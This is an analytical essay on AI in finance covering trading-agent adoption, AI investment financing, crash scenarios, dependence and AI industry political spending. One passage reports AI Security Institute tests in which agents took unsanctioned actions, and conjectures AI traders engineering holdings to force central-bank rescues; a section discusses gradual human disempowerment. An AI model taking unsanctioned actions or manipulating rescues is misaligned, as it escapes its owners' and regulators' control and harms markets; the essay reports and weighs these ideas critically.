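Software already places most of the orders in the largest stock markets, but most of these programs are not AI agents. Many follow fixed rules, as the seller's program did in the 2010 flash crash, or split a human manager's large order into smaller ones. So a high share of automated trading does not mean that AI systems choose what to buy.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, asked firms about AI agents in their fourth survey of the technology, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). They published it on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these figures for the 105 firms that answered in full:

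| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to be using agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades. Agents that write code or help with office work were the most common. All the figures are self-reported. The percentages also do not measure how much money the agents handle, so one very large firm could matter more than dozens of small ones.

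JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions was still limited. The committee does not assume that their use will stay limited. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes agents as more sophisticated than in July, and recent incidents as further evidence that they are hard to control.

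People in the industry disagree about how soon AI agents will take over trading, and their views usually match their interests. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), the head of Nansen, a company that sells crypto data, said that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. That is more likely to happen on crypto exchanges, where bots already trade, than at a large bank.

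Private investors may also adopt agents faster than banks do, since they don't need a risk committee's approval. Robinhood is bringing agents to its customers. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) is sceptical, noting that most people who trade individual shares lose money or underperform. If agents trade the same way, they could handle a growing share of orders while their owners' accounts shrink.

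Trading profits alone would take a long time to give AI a large share of the market. American AI hedge funds held $12 billion in 2024, roughly 0.02 per cent of the value of American shares. Even if their assets grew 10 per cent a year faster than the market, with no payouts and no limit on size, they would need about 40 years to reach 1 per cent. New clients could bring in money much faster, and often do after a fund has a few good years, whether or not those results came from skill.

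## How share prices fund the growth of AI

In October 2026 Meta alone planned to raise $97.5 billion from investors, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). That is about eight times what American AI hedge funds held in 2024. People who buy AI companies' shares and bonds supply far more money for AI than trading programs earn, so speculation on AI companies has the best chance of closing the feedback loop.

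When investors expect AI to be very profitable, they pay more for AI companies' shares. High share prices make it cheaper for those companies to raise money for chips and data centres. The extra computing power helps them build better models, which lead investors to expect even higher profits.

### From share prices to data centres

Suppose an AI company needs to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. If investors value the company at $500 billion before the sale, it must give the new shareholders about 9 per cent of its shares. If they value it at $1 trillion, it gives up about 5 per cent. A high valuation also reassures lenders, because shareholders would lose their money first.

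A company gains from a high share price only when it sells shares or uses them as payment. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). The buyers gained from that rise, and Anthropic would benefit only if the price were still high when it next needed money.

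The largest companies depend less on their share prices because much of the money they invest comes from other businesses, namely advertising, shopping and cloud computing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest financial year. But the other four companies all invested more than their operations brought in during the third quarter, leaving them with negative free cash flow.

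Borrowing covers part of the gap. The Bank of England expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about 37 per cent of the $828 billion, although the two figures cover slightly different companies and some of the bonds may replace older debt. In December 2025 the Bank reported estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies.

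Older research suggests that share prices affect investment most at companies that need outside money. In a 2003 study, Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found that investment by the American companies most dependent on selling shares was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent. By this reasoning, a fall in share prices should hurt a young AI company or a specialist data-centre firm much more than Microsoft.

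### How far new money moves the market

An investor's purchase can raise the market's total value by more than she spends. Suppose a fund owns every share, worth 80 in total, and holds 20 in bonds and cash. Its rules require it to keep 80 per cent of its money in shares. If a newcomer buys 1 of shares from the fund, its bonds and cash rise to 21, so it must now hold 84 in shares. There are no new shares to buy, so the price has to rise until the fund's remaining shares are worth 84. Including the newcomer's, all shares are then worth about 85, so a purchase of 1 has added about 5 to the market's value.

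In a 2021 paper, *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that each dollar moved into shares raised the market's value by about $5, with plausible estimates from $3 to $8. They measured how the whole market moved when particular large investors bought or sold unusually heavily for reasons of their own. In most earlier theories the effect is close to zero, because other investors sell as soon as the price rises above fundamental value.

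Economists dispute whether such methods measure what they are meant to. Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp argue that an investor's response to a higher price depends on how long she expects it to last. She has little reason to sell if she thinks the rise is permanent, but she might sell quickly if she expects the price to fall back next month. The same estimate may therefore not apply to both a brief surge of buying and a boom lasting several years.

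The estimate also applies to money entering the market as a whole. Selling a bank's shares to buy Nvidia's adds nothing to that total, and buying a single company's shares seems to have a much smaller multiplier, around 1. Still, much of the money that enters the market now goes into AI companies' shares automatically. In late 2025, seven technology companies, most of them big spenders on AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, so about a third of every dollar put into a fund tracking that index went into their shares.

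If the multiplier is 5, selling new shares also strongly restrains a boom. In the example above, if a company sells the fund new shares worth 1, the fund's bonds and cash fall to 19 and its target for shares falls to 76, including the new ones. The value of the existing shares therefore falls from 80 to 75. By this arithmetic, if Meta raised its whole $97.5 billion by selling shares, existing shares across the market would lose about $490 billion, or a little under 1 per cent. The effect would be smaller if the people Meta paid with that money put some of it back into shares.

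### Caballero's model of speculative growth

In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (January 2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero argues that high AI valuations are "rational but fragile" and can help create the income that later justifies part of them. In his account, AI capital does work that people used to do, so the return on each additional data centre falls more slowly than it would for ordinary machinery. More of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. As savings grow, investors accept lower returns, which makes any future income worth more today.

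An investor who expects others to keep paying high share prices can be right to pay them too, because that money funds AI growth that eventually makes investors richer and lowers the return they demand. But if enough investors expect the others to stop, prices fall, growth slows, and the extra wealth and savings never appear, so the pessimists are right too. High valuations therefore last only while enough investors expect the others to keep paying them, much as a bank stays open only while most depositors expect the others to leave their money in.

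Caballero changed part of this argument in June. In the revised paper, *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), an economy with a lot of AI capital can still sustain itself, but an economy that starts with little can reach that level only if investors overvalue AI for a while, because rational prices would not take it there.

The return that owners demand depends on their wealth, W:

required return = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

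Here ρ is the return they would demand with almost no wealth, and θ measures how strongly growing wealth makes them save. Capital can stay constant only when one more unit earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. The table uses invented numbers that follow Caballero's equations. Depreciation is 5 per cent a year, ρ is 10 per cent, θ is 0.01, and wealth equals the amount of capital.

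| Capital | Yearly income from another 100 | Yearly cost of holding it | With rational prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3 | 13.3 | Capital stays at 20 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 12.1 | Capital shrinks |
| 67 | 11.0 | 11.0 | Threshold |
| 100 | 11.0 | 10.0 | Capital grows |
| 181 | 8.6 | 8.6 | Capital stays at 181 |

Income stays at 11 through the middle of the table because AI capital and ordinary capital grow together, while the cost of holding capital keeps falling as owners get richer. An economy with 181 units of capital can last, but to reach that level from 20, investors must keep building while each new unit earns less than it costs. They will do this only if they wrongly expect a higher return.

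In the model, investors gradually learn that the extra return isn't coming. If they first overestimate it by x percentage points, their error after t years is x ÷ (1 + ht), where h is their initial speed of learning. With h at 0.5, an error of 6 points shrinks to 2 points after four years. With h at 0.1, an error of 4 points is still almost 3 points by then. Moderate optimism that fades slowly can therefore fund more building than extreme optimism that fades quickly.

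Share prices eventually fall whether or not the boom succeeds. If they fall before capital passes the threshold, the economy returns to where it started. If they fall later, investors lose money but the capital remains. In the model, wages then end up higher, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that the boom had been a waste.

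Caballero doesn't estimate where the threshold is or how close the real economy is to it, and he describes his charts as illustrative. If the rich did not demand lower returns as their wealth grew (a θ of zero), there would be only one stable level of capital, and a boom would have no permanent effect. The result also depends on how fast capital wears out. In the table's example, raising depreciation from 5 to 8 per cent a year removes the high stable level, and AI chips lose value faster than that.

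The revised model also predicts that interest rates rise during the boom and fall only after enough capital is in place. The predicted rise fits late 2026. The Bank of England thinks demand for AI capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, and Xinhua reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said the AI buildout was adding to inflation. But higher energy prices had also pushed up rates, and any large investment boom would probably raise them, so the rise only weakly supports the rest of the model.

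Higher rates also limit the feedback loop. If a company's income is 5 this year and grows 5 per cent a year forever, investors who want an 8 per cent return will pay 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about 167. If they want 9 per cent, they will pay only 125. A boom that raises the required return by one percentage point could lower this company's value by a quarter.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

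Some firms that sell equipment to AI companies also invest in them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in a customer, which spends all $10 on chips that cost $3 to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $7 and owns a stake in the customer. If investors value its shares at 30 times profit and expect such sales every year, its market value rises by $210. But no outside customer has paid yet. If the chipmaker's customer goes bankrupt, the chipmaker has in effect given away chips that cost it $3.

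CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from data centres full of Nvidia chips, is a well-documented case. In September 2025 it disclosed that Nvidia, already a shareholder, had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032. The agreement had an initial value of $6.3 billion. A promise like this makes lenders more willing to fund CoreWeave, which can then buy more of Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

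Suppliers in many industries, including carmakers, routinely lend customers the money to buy their products. This works if the customer eventually earns enough from outsiders to repay the loan. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new phone and internet companies, several of which went bankrupt without repaying the loans.

Lenders were very doubtful about CoreWeave by November 2026. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $12.70 a year for every $100 of debt (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). If lenders recovered 40 per cent after a default, this price would cover about a one-in-five risk of default each year, though part of it pays the insurer for taking the risk. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and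 yielded around 18 per cent (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). At that rate, borrowing $1 billion costs $180 million a year in interest, so a data centre has to be extremely profitable to be worth building.

### Did spending slow when prices fell?

If high share prices drive AI spending, it should slow when they fall. Investors have given this a few rough tests.

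In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, and it lost nearly $600 billion of market value. Eight days later Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and it spent about $91 billion. Nvidia's share price had recovered by the summer.

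The fall in software shares in early 2026 reflected more confidence in AI, not less. Amazon and Alphabet announced large increases in spending during the first week of February, while software shares were falling. By late October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had raised their spending plans again.

| Company | Plan for 2026, announced in January or February | Plan by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | $220 billion |
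| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | up to $145 billion |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, unsettled investors again in mid-2026, but it did not visibly slow spending either. After the mid-year results, an August article carried the headline *As AI spend continues to soar* (Shaw, 2026), and the three companies announced their increases in October, also after K3.

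These episodes suggest that share prices have little effect on the largest companies' spending, at least for a few months. This makes a sudden halt in spending less likely, but weakens the case for a feedback loop between share prices and spending. If Alphabet hardly reacts when share prices fall, rising prices were probably not its main reason for spending so much. Rising prices could still affect spending more than falling prices do, because a company can sign contracts during a boom that it can't easily cancel afterwards. The Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud companies' debts and other commitments, including leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

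The share price falls of autumn 2026 were a harder test. In October the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value, partly because Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had raised their spending forecasts. Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day percentage fall on record after it reported weak search advertising and a sharp increase in cash burn. Investors had begun to respond to higher spending by selling shares, which is a form of negative feedback.

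On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 lost another $2.5 trillion as investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction threatened about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Detrow (2026), in *Tech stocks end the week on a down note, despite Anthropic's mega-IPO*, reported that the market fell two weeks later despite Anthropic's share sale and strong results from Nvidia.

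Smaller companies were affected sooner, as the 2003 study would predict. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another data-centre firm, fell by half or more between 6 October and 5 November. The biggest companies had not announced general cuts by late November, and Morgan Stanley still forecast more than $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2027. But data centres can take years to plan and build, so these falls may not show up in spending until well into 2027. No fall in AI shares since 2022 has lasted long enough to show what the largest companies would do in a slump of several years.

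### Real revenue and borrowed money

Optimists can point to paying customers. Amazon's cloud business was growing faster in October 2026, Microsoft forecast strong cloud growth, and Reuters reported that results from Microsoft and SpaceX showed AI spending starting to pay off. Prices have also dropped. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower prices can attract customers who would not have paid the old price.

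Lower prices help sellers only if use grows faster than prices fall. If the price falls by 90 per cent, customers must use ten times as much AI to keep revenue the same. *Russell's Teapot*, a sceptical working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists a growing price war, cash shortages at important AI firms and strain in private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) among its warning signs. Its concern about private credit is with funds that have lent to both software companies and data centres. If AI ruins the software companies, these funds could have less to lend to the data centres that run AI.

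Part of cloud revenue also depends on investors' confidence. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion of contracted future sales. OpenAI was losing money and relied on investors to help pay its bills. If they lost confidence, much of this demand could disappear. Cloud revenue from banks, hospitals and shops is therefore better evidence for the optimists than revenue from other AI companies.

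In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A cloud company can arrange for a separate legal entity to borrow money and build a data centre, then promise to lease the data centre or cover certain losses. The debt may not appear on the cloud company's balance sheet, but the company still has to pay if the project goes badly. Different lenders may also rely on promises from the same few companies, so a fall in expected AI revenue could hurt all these lenders at once.

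The Bank found that AI investment had supported growth, that recent market falls had spread little to other markets, and that the British financial system had been resilient. It did not predict a crash, but it was concerned that in a worse shock, investors who had borrowed money and lost it on AI shares might have to sell government bonds as well. Banks also seem to want less exposure to AI. Faisal writes that Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass on some of their AI-related loans to other investors.

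*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that the AI boom has not involved the widespread household borrowing of past housing bubbles. This should limit the damage from a crash, because in the 2008 crisis millions of families cut their spending as they struggled to repay their mortgages.

The optimistic reading fits Microsoft well, since it could pay for its data centres without selling shares. The pessimistic reading fits companies like CoreWeave, which need lenders to stay confident for years. But the two groups are connected, because the large companies rent computing power from the smaller ones and have promised to support some of their debts.

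### What a crash would leave behind

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. One of them, Global Crossing, was worth about $47 billion at its peak. It went bankrupt in January 2002, and that August two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. The cables still worked, and owners who had paid so little for them could charge low prices and still make a profit. Cheap capacity of this kind, funded mostly by the original shareholders and lenders, later helped online video and cloud computing to grow.

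The data centres left after a crash would wear out sooner than fibre. Suppose that 60 of every 100 dollars buys chips that last five years, and the other 40 buys buildings and power equipment that last 20. Five years after a crash, with no new investment, the 100 dollars of assets would be worth only 30. The same amount of fibre, if it lasts 25 years, would still be worth 80. In Caballero's terms, an economy that had passed the threshold could slip back below it if a long slump stopped companies from replacing their chips.

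Trained models would outlast the chips that produced them, because copying a model costs almost nothing and running it takes much less computing power than training it. Sites with planning permission and a grid connection would also keep their value, since both are slow to obtain. The most likely buyers would be companies with plenty of cash from other businesses, so a crash could leave the few firms that had depended least on the boom owning more of the world's computing power.

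## How gains could turn into lasting dependence

After a crash, the companies that still owned data centres and models would keep their influence only if customers and governments found it hard to do without them. How hard that would be depends on what people had given up by then.

Suppose a fund has replaced its analysts with an AI service, and hiring and training a new team would cost $3 million. If the fund would have to borrow that money at 10 per cent, it would pay $300,000 a year in interest, so it has no reason to switch back until the service costs over $300,000 a year more than human analysts. If experienced analysts become scarce and a new team costs $10 million, that threshold rises to $1 million a year. This is entrenchment on a small scale, because the fund keeps using AI even though it would hire people if it were starting afresh.

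A fall in AI shares might not test this dependence, because a glut of computing power could make the service cheaper. A harder test would come if several suppliers went bankrupt and the survivors raised their prices.

### Asymmetric understanding

In his Jackson Hole paper, Brunnermeier traces this kind of dependence to what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one party can predict how a second will respond to events, but the second party's best account of the first is systematically wrong.

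Asymmetric understanding differs from the asymmetric information that economists usually study. A used-car dealer may know that an engine is faulty when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer understands what a faulty engine is and can pay a mechanic to check. With asymmetric understanding, an outside expert can't help either, because nobody can translate how the AI agent decides into terms that people use.

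Brunnermeier's main example is a 2016 game of Go in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators took AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move for a mistake and saw only later that it had helped to win the game. Once they understood why the move was good, the asymmetry between AI and people on that point disappeared. So the asymmetry lasts only while AI produces surprises faster than people can explain them.

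People can also rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it worked, and the discovery did not change how doctors used it. But a trading agent, unlike aspirin, may change its behaviour when a regulator changes a rule, so its past behaviour is a poorer guide to what it will do next.

AI traders could entrench their owners' influence by exploiting central bank rescues. Central banks' speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data, so AI traders might learn exactly when a central bank will step in to rescue a market. They could then arrange their holdings so that refusing a rescue would do more damage than granting one. Their owners would keep money and influence that they would otherwise have lost in a crash.

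This is conjecture. Bankers already take risks because they expect to be rescued, but Brunnermeier gives no case of an AI system setting such a trap. He says researchers still need to develop a measure of the gap in understanding.

There is better evidence that people cannot fully anticipate AI agents. He cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, although the testers had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. This supports only half of the claim, because an erratic system can be hard to predict even if it cannot predict people. The evidence that agents can predict people is mixed. Gemini-3-Flash profited by predicting other forecasters in the Hommes market, but those forecasters were also language models. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, four models missed useful information in other traders' orders. People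 also know many things that never reach a training set, such as what a client said over lunch.

### Two loops that encourage delegation

Brunnermeier describes two feedback loops that could widen the gap. In the learning loop, people delegate more work to AI, and their requests teach AI companies more about that work. The companies use what they learn to improve their models, so people delegate more. For example, a fund that asks a model to find weaknesses in its trading strategy has to describe the strategy first, so it gives away valuable knowledge before it gets an answer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called this the "Reverse Information Paradox".

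Contracts weaken this loop, because the main AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data by default, though a supplier can still see which services people buy. A bank can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers without sending its requests to the developer.

If the learning loop were very strong, the company with the most customers should pull further ahead. But Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50 per cent in late 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic overtook it. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, an early lead in customers did not guarantee a lasting one.

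In the complexity loop, price changes become harder to explain as more AI agents trade with each other. Human traders hesitate to buy when prices fall for reasons they don't understand, because prices may keep falling. Some leave the market and others hand their trading to AI, which makes prices even harder to explain.

Parts of this happened before modern AI. Regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash, and not everyone accepted it. The last step is doubtful, because a confused investor can buy an index fund and stop trying to explain prices. Brunnermeier expects such funds to lose some of their appeal if prices become less informative, but they would still be cheap and simple for most savers. The loop has barely started in regulated finance, where 2 per cent of the British firms surveyed in 2026 used agents that acted with little human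 involvement.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to expect slow delegation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. A bank may have a capable trading agent for years before it rewrites its risk rules, retrains its staff and decides who is responsible for a loss.

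If their argument is right, people will have more time to notice dependence and respond. Dependence may still be hard to reverse, because an organisation that takes ten years to build its procedures around AI may need just as long to remove it.

### Lost skills

Brunnermeier compares reliance on AI to satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without a screen. In his financial example, as more people pay by card, banks remove cash machines and the vans and depots that supply them. During the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked. A country that had dismantled its cash system could not have rebuilt it in time to help.

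Some direct evidence suggests that AI erodes skill, but it comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Comparable measurements of traders or analysts would be useful.

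Trading has already lost much of its human workforce to older software. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs' share-trading desk in New York had shrunk from 600 traders in 2000 to two. Human traders could not quickly replace the programs, which is one reason switching off AI traders may be harder than it sounds.

Skills can disappear before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to do an analyst's job in five years, fewer will train as analysts. Firms that expect the same will stop hiring trainees. Five years later there are too few analysts, and firms need AI even if it is worse than everyone expected.

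Investors' enthusiasm for AI could persuade people to abandon a skill, and a later crash would not bring the skill back. This is Soros's reflexivity applied to careers, and it is the most direct way for speculation about AI to have a lasting effect. A shortage of analysts should eventually raise their pay and attract new trainees, but training takes years and needs experienced people to teach. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effect.

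### A few suppliers

Dependence on AI gives a particular company power only if customers can't easily switch suppliers. If many firms cannot replace a supplier, Brunnermeier calls it a choke point, because its prices and breakdowns affect all of them at once.

Finance already has choke points below the level of AI models, such as cloud providers. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted the crypto exchange Coinbase, Robinhood and several British banks for hours. A year later Amazon's cloud business was growing faster than before, so the failure evidently did not drive away many customers.

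The data on dependence on AI models are mixed. One provider dominates chatbot use, but chatbot users can open a rival's website in seconds. Business use was spread more evenly among suppliers in Menlo's figures, yet only 11 per cent of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year. Two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same company. Some may have been satisfied, and others may have found that their instructions and tests worked only with their existing supplier.

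Cheap open models are the strongest protection against a supplier with too much power. A supplier that doubles its prices will lose customers to models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and nobody can take back a copy that a bank has already downloaded. Brunnermeier wants regulators to keep switching easy before a few firms become dominant.

Open models do much less to reduce dependence on AI in general, because they make AI cheaper and so encourage more firms to give up the human alternative. A bank that downloads its model still needs chips and a data centre, and after a crash a few cash-rich companies might own most of those.

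### How one kind of power buys another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. In January 2025, they put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American output and workers' pay at about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, these institutions could prosper without serving people so well, even if nobody planned it.

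Markets "have no inherent ethical prohibitions", they write, and will supply whatever somebody pays for. If AI systems make more of the purchases and investments, markets will respond to those systems. In the more extreme version of the argument, people lose any real part in economic decisions. Trading could become too fast for people to take part in, and the economy too complicated to regulate.

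However, speed alone does not take ownership away from people. The programs that traded during the flash crash were too fast for a person to follow, but people still owned the firms that ran them. A pension fund that changes its holdings twice a year does not need to trade in milliseconds. Complexity is the more serious part of the warning, because owners who cannot judge what their agents are doing have little basis for giving them different instructions.

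The paper's main contribution is to explain why one institution may fail to correct another. If AI companies become much richer, they can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and several of them already own large social media sites. If this produces friendlier laws and public opinion, they become richer still. The government could tax them and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. But then it would depend on AI companies for its income, and citizens would depend on the government for theirs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't need to tax them.

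One reply is that people would still own the AI. Legally, a trading agent's profits belong to a person or company, and even Truth Terminal's wallet needs a human organisation to hold it. On this view, AI could make a small group of shareholders very powerful, which is a serious problem but different from people as a whole losing control.

Legal ownership may not be enough to keep people in control, though. An owner who checks every decision will work more slowly than a rival who checks none, so competition rewards owners who delegate. The paper also cites an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to industrialists. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the landowners lost power to other people, who gained from it.

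The paper acknowledges that its argument is a theory about the future. It proposes measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. The British survey of AI agents is a crude first attempt at such measurements. The link from economic to political power can already be examined more easily, because American law requires companies to disclose much of what they spend on political influence.

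### What the political money has bought

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, and to groups that hide their donors. The total equals about two hours of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned for the year. Political spending on this scale could easily continue even if a crash stopped data centre construction.

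The money went to groups with opposing aims. A network called Leading the Future, funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stronger rules could also suit large AI companies, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

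Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. These are some of the races in that account:

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
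| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer; Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

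In New York and Florida, the side with more AI money lost. Leading the Future got the result it wanted against Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. We cannot tell from a handful of races how the candidates would have done without the money, and super PACs choose which races to enter. Still, we see little sign in these races that AI companies can buy a close election.

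AI donors may instead be buying caution from politicians. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a strategy they borrowed from the crypto industry of building up a huge fund and using it to punish a few opponents. A politician who sees what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and that would not show up in election results. But the threat works only if attack advertisements do harm, and by autumn the industry's support had become a liability. Graham's opponent, for example, called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

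*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites polls in which more than three-quarters of Americans were worried about the growth of AI and seven in ten opposed data centres in their own area. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. These votes are a form of negative feedback, since more building produced more opposition.

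Lobbying attracts less attention than campaign advertising, and it is growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Some of the money supports regulation, such as Public First's $15 million for Bores, so a campaigner exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

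Congress has done little about AI so far, though members have introduced at least 99 related bills in the current Congress. In June a bipartisan draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)). The inaction suits companies that want few rules but disappointed those that wanted a national standard. It does not show that lobbying was the cause, because most bills on any subject fail.

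Blocking a law also takes much less support than passing one. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers increasingly willing to regulate. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that a bill must survive a possible veto from a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain it. The industry could therefore fail to persuade the public, lose most of its close races, and still avoid strict federal rules for years. States and towns can act without Congress, which is why a federal law preempting state laws matters so much to Leading the Future.

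### Pensions, growth and the fear of a crash

Governments might also protect AI companies because so many voters own their shares. Suppose a saver has a pension of $100,000, with $60,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. If seven technology companies make up a third of that index, she has about $20,000 in them. Whatever she thinks of AI, she loses about a tenth of her pension if their shares halve.

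Economic growth creates a similar exposure. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. He thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so growth would not have been close to zero. Rouhandeh writes that the Trump administration has bet its economic platform on AI. A government in that position has a reason to avoid rules that could end the boom, but there is no good measurement of how much this has changed any decision.

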